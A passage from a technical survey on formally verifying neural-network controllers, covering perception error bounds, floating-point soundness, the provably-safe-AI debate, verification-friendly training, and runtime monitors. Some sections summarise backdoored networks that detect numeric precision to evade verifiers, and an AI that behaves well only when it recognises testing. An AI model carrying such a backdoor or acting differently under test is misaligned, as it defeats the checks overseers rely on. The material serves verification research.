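Robustness proofs usually let every pixel brighten or darken independently by up to the same amount, which must be 0.3 to cover this fog. Suppose a runway has a painted line of brightness 0.75 on asphalt of brightness 0.25. The allowed images then include one in which the line is darker than the asphalt, with brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55. Fog cannot produce that image, but the proof succeeds only if the policy handles it. A much smaller limit would exclude such images, but it would no longer cover the fog.

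A shadow, a skid mark or a different airport can change some pixels completely, so even a wide interval around the original image may not cover the new image. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter.

### A generative model of the images

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates the images. The policy steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s, using a camera on the right wing. It receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

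The image model is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that affects the picture, such as which part of a centre-line dash is visible. The team trained the model on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, then trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers cannot handle the original design.

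Connecting the generator's output to the policy's input gives one network with four inputs instead of 128. The team divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all values of the other two inputs, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts on it, if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The computed set stops changing at that point, so it is an invariant and the guarantee has no time limit.

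This guarantee covers an unlimited run, but the images behind it come from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds. The team left other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these represent the training images, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. These distances showed that another version of the simplified generator produced only views between two dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that version would not have covered any image in which the aircraft passes a dash.

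Even the better generator almost never reproduces a training image exactly, so strictly speaking, the proof covers hardly any of the simulator's images. The team planned to also allow a small error in each pixel around every generated image, which could close this gap. Neither the proof nor the distance measure shows whether the simulator's images resemble what a real camera would record.

### Statistical bounds on perception errors

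Geng and colleagues do not model the images at all. They treat the camera and the perception network as one instrument that reports the true value of some quantity plus an error:

$$y_t = g(x_t) + v_t$$

Here g(x) might be the car's position, and v is the error in the estimate of g(x). The verifier needs only a bound on v, and the method gets that bound from data.

The bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In its simplest form for whole runs, the engineer records N runs, notes the largest error in each and sorts these N numbers. For a guarantee with probability 1 − α, the bound is the number in position

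$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore at most the k-th number with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error.

A single bound for the whole run can be very loose, because a few difficult moments determine it. Giving each time step its own bound requires dividing α among the steps. For 90 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 1/1,800, and a finite bound then requires at least 1,799 runs, because with fewer k exceeds N. More sophisticated methods share information between time steps, and Geng and colleagues used one as their baseline.

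Their own method assigns bounds to regions of the state space, because perception errors often depend more on where the car is than on the time. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries of the regions and each region's share of the 5%. The reachability tool Verisig then adds the bound for the current region to the measurement at every step.

They tested this on two systems. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem, a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A perception network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images that the team blurred. The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. Both experiments used 4,000 runs, half of them for testing. For each method, the table shows the variant with the smallest reachable sets.

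| Measure | Mountain Car, bounds by region | Mountain Car, bounds by time | Racing car, bounds by region | Racing car, bounds by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 7 | – | 9 | – |
| Steps | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Verified distance from the walls | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
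| Verification time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |

On Mountain Car, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than the baseline's, but verification took more than five times as long. When the track was divided into only two regions, the sets were larger than the baseline's, so the benefit depends on dividing the track finely enough. On the racing car, the difference in size was negligible.

Much of the computing time needed to verify the racing car is due to its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When the error bound leaves the direction uncertain, the verifier has to follow both options as separate branches. To limit the work, Geng and colleagues merged similar branches. With at most 300 branches per step, they proved that the car stays at least about 21 cm from the walls. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the computing time to 49 hours but reduced the proved distance to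 9 cm.

The resulting guarantee is that a run stays inside the computed sets with a probability of at least 95%. Unlike the earlier guarantees, which hold for every starting position in a box, this one allows a particular position to fail every time if it is rare enough in the data. The 95% is also an average over the sets of recordings that the engineers might have collected, so the true probability for one set can be slightly lower, as some of the test results suggest.

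Conformal prediction gives a measured lower bound on assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption holds, but only for the assumed limit on perception error. With a 95% bound, up to one run in 20 can still exceed that limit and fall outside the proof. Reducing that to one run in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded runs. For the racing car, whose runs last five seconds, that is about 58 days of continuous driving.

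The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues included blur in their recordings, so their bounds account for it, but fog or a dirty lens could produce larger errors. The controller affects which states the car visits, so a new controller needs new recordings.

The 95% does not account for errors in the equations of motion. The racing car's model assumes that the tyres never slip. With the model's constants, the car approaches 2.4 m/s and, at full steering, follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 m/s², or 35% of gravity. Tyres on a clean, dry floor can usually provide that, but on a dusty or wet floor the car might slide out of the computed sets even if every measurement were perfect.

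### Proofs over real numbers and floating-point networks

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

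Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. They attacked MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, on the task of proving that an image classifier gives the same answer for all images close to a given one. They first darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove this. They then searched the nearby images covered by the proof for the one closest to being misclassified, and added tiny random changes to it until rounding changed the classifier's answer.

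Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same arithmetic, which makes 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 of them, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with small colour photographs. The implementation with the most successes, 32 of the 82, uses a faster but less accurate way to compute convolutions. The over-approximating verifier CROWN was too imprecise to prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it gave no false proofs for them, but it did give false proofs for a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves.

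The attack shows that false proofs exist, but it requires images adjusted to within about 10⁻⁷ of the verifier's limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a more serious weakness, which affects ordinary images if an attacker supplies the network. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular computer.

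Their attack adds a neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the rest of the network can use it to switch on harmful behaviour. Their digit classifier was 98.11% accurate in one environment and 0.11% accurate in the other.

Other versions detect the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. One of these networks, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

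Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three different settings. All missed the backdoor that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect the order of addition, although none of the eight tested environments triggered that order-detecting backdoor. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because it would model the network in real numbers even more closely, while the deployed network rounds its results. Szász and colleagues suggest that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. For example, if the computer always adds in the same order, the verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

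*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much floating-point error matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray studied a formally verified certifier that bounds how sharply a network's output can change as its input changes. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates existed only for input changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the usual test allows changes of 0.141 to 0.3. A search of the test images found no false certificate at those larger sizes.

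Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing, and the accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large intermediate values made the rounding errors about a million times larger, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. After a similar change to a classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of its certificates were false.

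Murray's remedy treats rounding error as a bounded disturbance. It keeps the real-number analysis and separately bounds how far rounding can move the output for any input in the permitted range. The method rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted, accepts most of the others, and takes milliseconds per image.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One of the examples is the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases over real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for 15 and slightly less for 15.000003.

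These studies all concern classifiers or isolated pieces of code, but the same reasoning applies to control policies. If rounding changes the commanded acceleration in the cruise control example by a millionth of a metre per second squared, the car's position after five seconds changes by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a small disturbance term would cover. A policy that chooses between discrete actions, such as ACAS Xu, can switch to a different action when two scores are nearly equal, so its proof has to allow for either action in those cases. For small policies that a developer trains in-house, rounding is probably a minor problem compared with errors in the model or the sensors, but it becomes serious when the network comes from someone the developer does not trust.

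### How far proofs reach into the physical world

Researchers disagree about whether proofs of this kind could make much more capable AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the formula for a closed-loop guarantee, the world model corresponds to the model f with its disturbances D, and the safety specification corresponds to the bad set B. The verifier corresponds to the tool that produces the proof.

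They argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems. Test results apply to situations that resemble the tests, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce that to less than 0.4%.

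The guarantee depends on the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues say should include all potential future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate them. They accept either one exact model or a probability distribution over several. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

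The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, makes a stronger claim in a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*. He describes the aim as making it impossible under the laws of physics for even a superintelligent adversary to cause harm.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to obtain models and data about initial conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute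 for work on the safety of AI itself.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, singles out these two critiques as the most substantive. In the wider debate, defenders of provable safety argue that known physical laws cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules. Critics reply that engineers rely on approximations that work only for particular applications, and add large safety margins to allow for what the approximations leave out.

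A safety margin, like a disturbance bound, allows for effects the model omits, and it works if someone can establish how large those effects are. Measurements can provide a good estimate for a car on a dry road, but nobody knows which effects to include when modeling how a new molecule acts on the human body, so there is no basis for choosing a bound.

Defenders also argue that engineers could avoid having to verify arbitrary AI systems by designing infrastructure to be provably safe and requiring an untrusted AI to submit a proof with every design or action. A small, trusted program would check each proof, which is far easier than finding one. This would remove the need to analyse the AI's internal workings, but the proof would still rely on a model of the surroundings and a definition of harm. Critics describe a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in a database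 elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe software that the engineers have never seen.

In 2024, some defenders expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD graduate by 2026, which they believed would make verification far more practical. The theorem-proving forecast has come true, as the computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show. AI has also become better at writing verified programs. Tegmark (2025) reports in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% within a year. When AI had to write both a program and its proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

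A messaging app is a favourable case because much of its environment is other software, which a model can describe exactly. Murray's work on rounding errors has the same advantage, since a published standard defines floating-point arithmetic. Murray developed the theory and its machine-checked proofs with generative AI, and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. A proof checker cannot replace this audit, because it does not check whether a definition matches what its author meant. The proofs also do not cover the program that issues the certificates, which is a separate Python implementation.

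Making proofs easier to produce can therefore help a great deal with the mathematical parts of a guarantee, such as finding an invariant or bounding a network's rounding errors. It does not provide the measurements on which a physical guarantee depends. An AI could extend the racing car's proof to a model with slipping tyres, but somebody would still have to measure the floor's grip, and measure it again if the floor got wet.

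## Widening the verified range and detecting when it is left

A developer can train a policy differently so that a verifier can prove properties over wider bounds or longer horizons, and can search for how far the bounds extend before a property fails. The developer can also estimate how often the machine reaches the region where the property fails, and have a second controller take over before it gets there.

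### Training for verifiability

Verifiers do well on policies whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, because the sets they compute then stay small from layer to layer and from step to step. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not encourage this, because the reward depends only on the states visited during training, and a sharp change in output between two of those states does not lower it. Adversarial training adds the most damaging perturbations that an attack can find, but a proof has to cover every other perturbation too.

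Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train on whole sets instead. Their method extends an algorithm with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the long-term reward of each action. At every step, the method encloses the observed state in a box that extends by ε in each direction and bounds all the actions that the actor might choose in that box. The machine carries out the action at the centre of this set. The method also bounds the critic's estimates for the same states and actions, and trains the critic to minimise

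$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\ln(\text{width})$$

Here c and "width" are the centre and width of the computed range of estimates, and y is the target value in ordinary training. The constant η sets the weight of the second term, which favours narrow ranges. Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the loss by the same amount whether the range is wide or narrow. The actor's training similarly moves the centre of the action set towards higher estimated reward while shrinking the set.

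Policies trained this way could be verified for input perturbations up to nine times as large as those for policies from standard training. However, the second term can also favour sluggish control. A policy that ignores its inputs is very easy to bound because its action set has zero width, but it cannot steer the system.

The 2026 competition includes a benchmark for this kind of training. A simulated robot starts in a square 0.2 wide, with heading and speed exactly zero. It must avoid an obstacle for six seconds, or 30 control periods, and finish in a goal region. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers of the same size, one with standard training and one with set-based training.

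| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, 135 s (640 pieces) | Proved, 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved, 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | Proved, 33 s (225 pieces) |

Both controllers satisfy the property, so the difference in time comes from how hard they are to analyse. A developer could use the saved time to verify a wider box, but the obstacle limits how wide it can be. If every further square of the same size also took CORA 2.3 seconds, it could cover about 180 of them in 412 seconds, enough for a square 13 times as wide. A square that wide around the same centre would overlap the obstacle, so the property would become false before the 412 seconds were used up.

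### Training for longer horizons

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) try to lengthen the verified horizon in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They assume that a known ReLU network describes the environment, so that a verifier can bound the policy and the environment together. They use a form of curriculum learning, in which the training task gets harder in stages.

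The method starts from a policy that an existing algorithm has trained to avoid collisions, and divides the initial set into cells. In stage k, a verifier bounds the states reachable from each cell after k steps. If the bounds for a cell overlap the unsafe set, that cell enters the training loss with a penalty for the overlap. For an obstacle between a and b and a computed range from l to u, the penalty can be

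$$\max(u-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0)$$

With an obstacle between 2 and 3 and a computed range from 1.5 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. It falls to zero once training lowers the top of the range to 2. Training can do this because the verifier's bounds are differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how each policy weight affects them.

Training for step 30 could make step 12 unsafe again, so the method keeps a list of cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe set at earlier steps and includes them in all later training. To save memory, it computes long horizons in blocks and adjusts the weights using only the last block.

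If some cells still fail at the end, the method groups them by the constraint they violate, trains a modified copy of the policy for each group, and repeats this until every cell has a policy proved safe. In operation, the machine looks up the policy for its starting state and uses it. This assumes that the starting state is measured accurately, because an error near the edge of a cell could select the wrong policy.

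Wu and colleagues compared the method with five algorithms that also penalise unsafe behaviour in training but do not use a verifier. The third and fourth columns give the largest number of steps for which the whole initial set was proved safe.

| Task | State variables | Steps, curriculum | Steps, best other method | Reward, curriculum | Reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 320–383 |
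| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287–393 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339–411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362–374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79–145 |

In lane following, the curriculum method's longer guarantee came with a reward 44% below that of the best other method. That method's policy was verified for only seven steps from the whole initial set, but the verifier could prove it safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the set. A developer who can keep the car out of the remaining 0.2% might well prefer that policy. For the drone with fixed obstacles, by contrast, the best other method's policy could be verified for 50 steps from only 60% of the initial set, and the curriculum method lost little or no reward.

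Full runs last 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of a run. For the remainder, Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states per task and found no violation. If the samples are independent, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, provided that starting states are drawn in the same way and the environment behaves like the model. They acknowledge that an invariant would give a stronger guarantee, but consider a finite horizon more practical.

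More recent work also uses verification during training and to guide repair. Shen and Chou run their fast reachability tool during training and include the size of the reachable sets in the objective for both the controller and a learned model of the machine. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs trained controllers that fail verification. For a single network call, the verifier identifies the inputs whose outputs must change, but repair is harder in a closed loop because any of the actions before a collision may have caused it. ReachECO uses reachability analysis to turn the requirement on future states into constraints for repairing the network.

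### Searching for the bounds

Amir and colleagues took Aurora's policy as given and searched for the packet loss at which it is certain to lower its sending rate. Widening an input range can never make a false property true, so the property changes from true to false at a single point.

The user chooses an upper limit P for the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets received) and a small tolerance for the two delay statistics. A binary search then searches for a lower limit such that Aurora lowers its rate whenever all ten sending ratios are between that limit and P. It starts with two candidates, 1, where this property is assumed to fail, and P, where it is assumed to hold. In each round, the verifier takes the midpoint m and looks for an input with all ten ratios between m and P for which Aurora does not lower its rate. If such an input exists, m replaces the failing candidate.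 Otherwise, m replaces the other one. The search stops when the two candidates are at most 1 apart.

Suppose that P is 17 and the property starts to hold at a lower limit of 4.3. The search then takes four queries:

| Range checked | Counterexample? | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 17 | No | 1 and 9 |
| 5 to 17 | No | 1 and 5 |
| 3 to 17 | Yes | 3 and 5 |
| 4 to 17 | Yes | 4 and 5 |

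The algorithm returns 5, which corresponds to a loss of 80% of packets. The true threshold is about 77%, so the rounding matters little here, but it matters far more at the lower end, where the step from 1 to 2 spans 0% to 50% loss. A finer stopping rule would add little time, since the whole search takes seconds. The algorithm also needs one final query to check its result, because it returns P unchecked if every midpoint has a counterexample.

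Amir and colleagues also search in the other direction, fixing the inputs and varying the output, to find a limit on how far Aurora can wrongly lower its rate on an excellent connection. The original property fails, but they can prove a weaker one with this limit, and an engineer can then judge whether a decrease of that size is acceptable.

The result is more useful for some versions of Aurora than for others that earn equal reward. For a version that fails only when the highest recent ratio is at least twice the lowest, the search returns a lower limit of roughly half of P, whatever P is, so the limit depends on the user's choice of P as much as on the policy. A better assumption would be that no recent ratio is more than twice another. This assumption can be written as a set of linear constraints, and it covers steady loss at any level.

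Other versions always lowered the rate when all the ratios stayed between 1 and some level M. A developer with traffic logs could count how often each version's failure condition occurs and deploy the version whose condition occurs least often.

Such a search varies one limit at a time. If the user allows more delay, the threshold for packet loss may rise, so a policy with many inputs has many largest boxes instead of one. The developer has to choose among them, preferably by how much of the real traffic each contains.

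### Measuring how much of a box fails

A pass/fail verification result is the same for a policy that fails on almost all of the input box as for one that fails in a single corner. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) therefore computes the violation rate, the share of the input box's volume on which a property fails. Its tool, ProVe, repeatedly splits the box and uses interval bounds to classify the pieces as safe or violating, down to a minimum size such as the precision of the robot's distance sensor.

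They applied this to six collision avoidance networks for aircraft, all with the maximum reward. The two properties required never turning left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turning right when one is close on the right. To estimate collisions, they compared each network's advice with the correct advice in dangerous situations.

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
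| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

A network that satisfied all 15 properties in the usual ACAS test set still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so a violation rate of zero covers only the properties someone chose to specify. In robot navigation, safety tended to get worse late in training as the robots learned shorter and riskier paths, although their success rate stayed the same.

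Counting violations is harder than finding one. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tool, Counting-ProVe, that estimates the violation rate instead of counting exactly. It halves the input domain s times, measures the violations in one of the pieces and multiplies by 2^s. The estimate has a probabilistic guarantee, but it is poor when the rate is below about 1%, presumably because a small violating region can easily lie outside the chosen piece. An exact tool is needed in those cases.

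### When a small violating volume matters

The 2021 study calls the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure. This is true only if the share of the machine's decisions made in violating states is no larger than those states' share of the volume. Suppose the policy violates a property in 1% of a box and makes ten decisions per second. If 30% of its decisions fall in that 1%, it violates the property 10,800 times per hour. If only one decision in ten million falls there, it does so about once every 278 hours.

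Both extremes are realistic. When inputs are closely linked, a machine can spend most of its time in a tiny part of the box. Aurora's "excellent conditions" require each of the ten latency ratios to lie between 1.00 and 1.01. If each ratio in the box ranges from 1 to 2, these conditions take up at most 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, yet a good connection may stay in them for hours. The version of Aurora that could keep lowering its sending rate on a perfect connection would have a violation rate of almost zero for that failure.

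In CartPole, by contrast, the states that the policy visited most often over 10,000 simulated episodes were far from those in which it violated a safety property. An outside push could still move the system into the violating states.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested 25 policies in a simple grid world for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions. Using the verification tool ProVe, they found that the policies violated the safety requirements on between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space. If the tests had covered the input space evenly, each policy should have collided about 60 to 108 times, so the tests evidently almost never reached the violating states. When the team started new tests close to those states, 1.1% to 2.1% ended in a collision.

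The contrast was larger for a wheeled robot that navigates without a map. Its ordinary collision rate was 1% to 2%, but it rose to 17% to 23% near the violating inputs, which made up 0.8% to 2.8% of the input space. This matters for deployment if, for example, the corridors in a new building put the robot near these inputs more often than the test environment did.

The dangerous regions also differed between policies. Four other policies with the same training collided in only 1% to 3% of tests near the first policy's violating inputs. The regions also moved within 20 updates during the training of a single policy. Repairing one region by further training may therefore create another, which is a reason to verify the whole box again after each repair. Larger networks tended to have higher violation rates. In the navigation task, the rate rose from 1.7% for the smallest network to 4.6% for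 the largest.

### Weighting by how often states occur

The natural correction is to weight each part of the box by how often the machine operates there. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the initial states into cells Cᵢ and estimate

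$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \approx \sum_i G(C_i)\,\bigl(1-\Pr(\text{safe from } C_i)\bigr)$$

where G(Cᵢ) is the probability that a run starts in cell i. If the verifier gives only yes or no for each cell, the sum is the probability of starting in a cell without a proof. This is the 1 − c of assumption coverage, applied to the starting state alone.

Their test case is a small underwater vehicle that learned to dock in a cage. They verified it from 500 initial states recorded in a water tank. The estimated failure probability was higher than in ordinary simulation, because they counted a start as unsafe whenever the computed reachable set touched the cage, even if the vehicle would have missed it. How much higher depends on the tool. The original version of their reachability tool made almost every start appear unsafe, too many for a useful estimate. Their improved version gave tighter sets and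 took 6.7 seconds on average instead of 128.5.

The profile came from random starts in the tank. Dong and colleagues checked that it stopped changing as they added samples, so they had enough data about the tank, but missions at sea may start differently. The method also requires a full model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

Bacci and Parker also formulate the problem as finding the set of initial states from which the probability of failure within k steps stays below a chosen threshold. Unlike a single probability, this set distinguishes safer starting states from riskier ones, so an operator can start the machine only from states inside it.

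### Monitoring and fallback controllers

The simplest run-time monitor checks only the starting state. Dong and colleagues did this with the real vehicle, releasing it only from starting points that the analysis had found safe. A monitor that keeps checking during the run can also react when an assumption fails later, but it needs a fallback, usually a simpler controller that can be verified over a wider range. This arrangement is called a simplex architecture.

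The combined system is safe if the fallback controller is safe from every state in which the switch can happen. To state this precisely, let R be an invariant of the fallback controller that contains no bad states, and let M be the set of states in which the monitor lets the learned policy π act. For a system with discrete steps, the condition is

$$x \in M \cap R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x,\pi(x),d) \in R \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

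If the run starts in R, it stays there. From a state in both M and R, the condition ensures that the learned policy leads to another state in R. From any other state in R, the fallback controller also leads to a state in R, because R is invariant under that controller. The guarantee has no time limit, and the monitor may return control to the learned policy whenever the state is back in M.

The monitor can also apply the test before each action, computing all the states that could follow and overriding the policy if any lies outside R. The learned policy then needs no proof, but the monitor must finish the computation within one control period.

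In the cruise control example, the fallback could be full braking. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the ego car can brake at 6 m/s², and the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The ego car needs 75 metres to stop and the lead car 56.25 metres. The ego car also covers 3 metres at constant speed before the monitor's next reading, 0.1 seconds later. If the brakes respond instantly, the monitor must intervene before the gap falls below about 22 metres. If the learned policy can accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.1 seconds, this minimum gap rises by 1.5 metres.

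A monitor that triggered only when the gap had shrunk to 15 metres would detect the problem too late to prevent a crash. The benchmark requires a gap of 52 metres at this speed, so the fallback would have ample room in normal driving. But if another car cuts in 12 metres ahead, the state leaves R in one step, and the guarantee is lost whichever controller is active.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, compute sets that could serve as R for a manoeuvre of fixed length. They start with a planned route and compute the sets backwards from the target, so that from every state in the set for step k, some permitted action leads into the set for step k + 1 despite any allowed disturbance. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. The sets guarantee that a safe action exists but not that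 the network chooses it, so the network's final guarantee is statistical and comes from conformal prediction. A monitor could turn this into a guarantee for every run by checking whether each action leads into the next set and replacing it if not. It would need a fast way to find a safe action, and Xu and colleagues note that the usual optimisation-based controllers are too slow for some real-time uses.

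Speed also limited the monitor that Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2021. It stores the parts of the input range where ProVe found violations and checks at every step whether the current input lies in one of them. For a robot arm that takes about 0.01 seconds per movement, the check was fast enough when violations were rare. With a violation rate of about 12%, the check took 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the movement. A policy with few violations is therefore both safer and easier to monitor. The monitor checks only one network call at a time, so it does not establish that a safe action remains available afterwards.

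Shen and Chou use reachability analysis to plan. Their planner samples possible action sequences, computes the reachable set for each, and uses those sets to improve the sequence. It starts from the current state, so it doesn't need one proof covering a large set of initial states. Each plan still has a finite horizon, so a safety guarantee with no time limit would require the plan to end in a state from which a fallback controller is safe.

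A monitor can detect only what the machine can measure. It can easily check whether a speed lies within its bounds, or whether the last step differed from the model's prediction by more than the allowed disturbance. It may miss an error in the camera's estimate of position unless a second sensor disagrees. The proof for the fallback controller also needs to cover a wider range of conditions than the proof for the learned policy. If both assume a dry road, switching controllers does not help on a wet one. Some machines, such as aeroplanes, lack an obvious fallback because they cannot stop partway through a journey as a car can.

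### What a published guarantee should report

A reader can judge whether a guarantee applies to a particular machine if its developers publish the following alongside the proof:

- Every bound and where it came from. A physical limit, a range in the training data, an expert's judgement and the largest box that the tool could finish are very different reasons for the same number. The list should include bounds on the environment model and the sensors.
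- The horizon in steps and in seconds, next to the length of real runs. For the lane-following policy above, this would be 80 steps out of 500. If the developers expect the guarantee to restart, they should show that the machine returns to the initial set.
- The share of logged runs that satisfied all the assumptions at once. The logs should come from the same policy. If all of 3,000 independent runs qualify, the true share is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. Supporting a share of 99.9999% would take about three million runs without an exception.
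- The results just outside the bounds. Developers can widen each bound by, say, 10% and run the verifier again. They should report separately where the wider property was proved, where the verifier gave up and where it found a counterexample, together with what the machine does in that counterexample and whether a fallback controller would take over in time.
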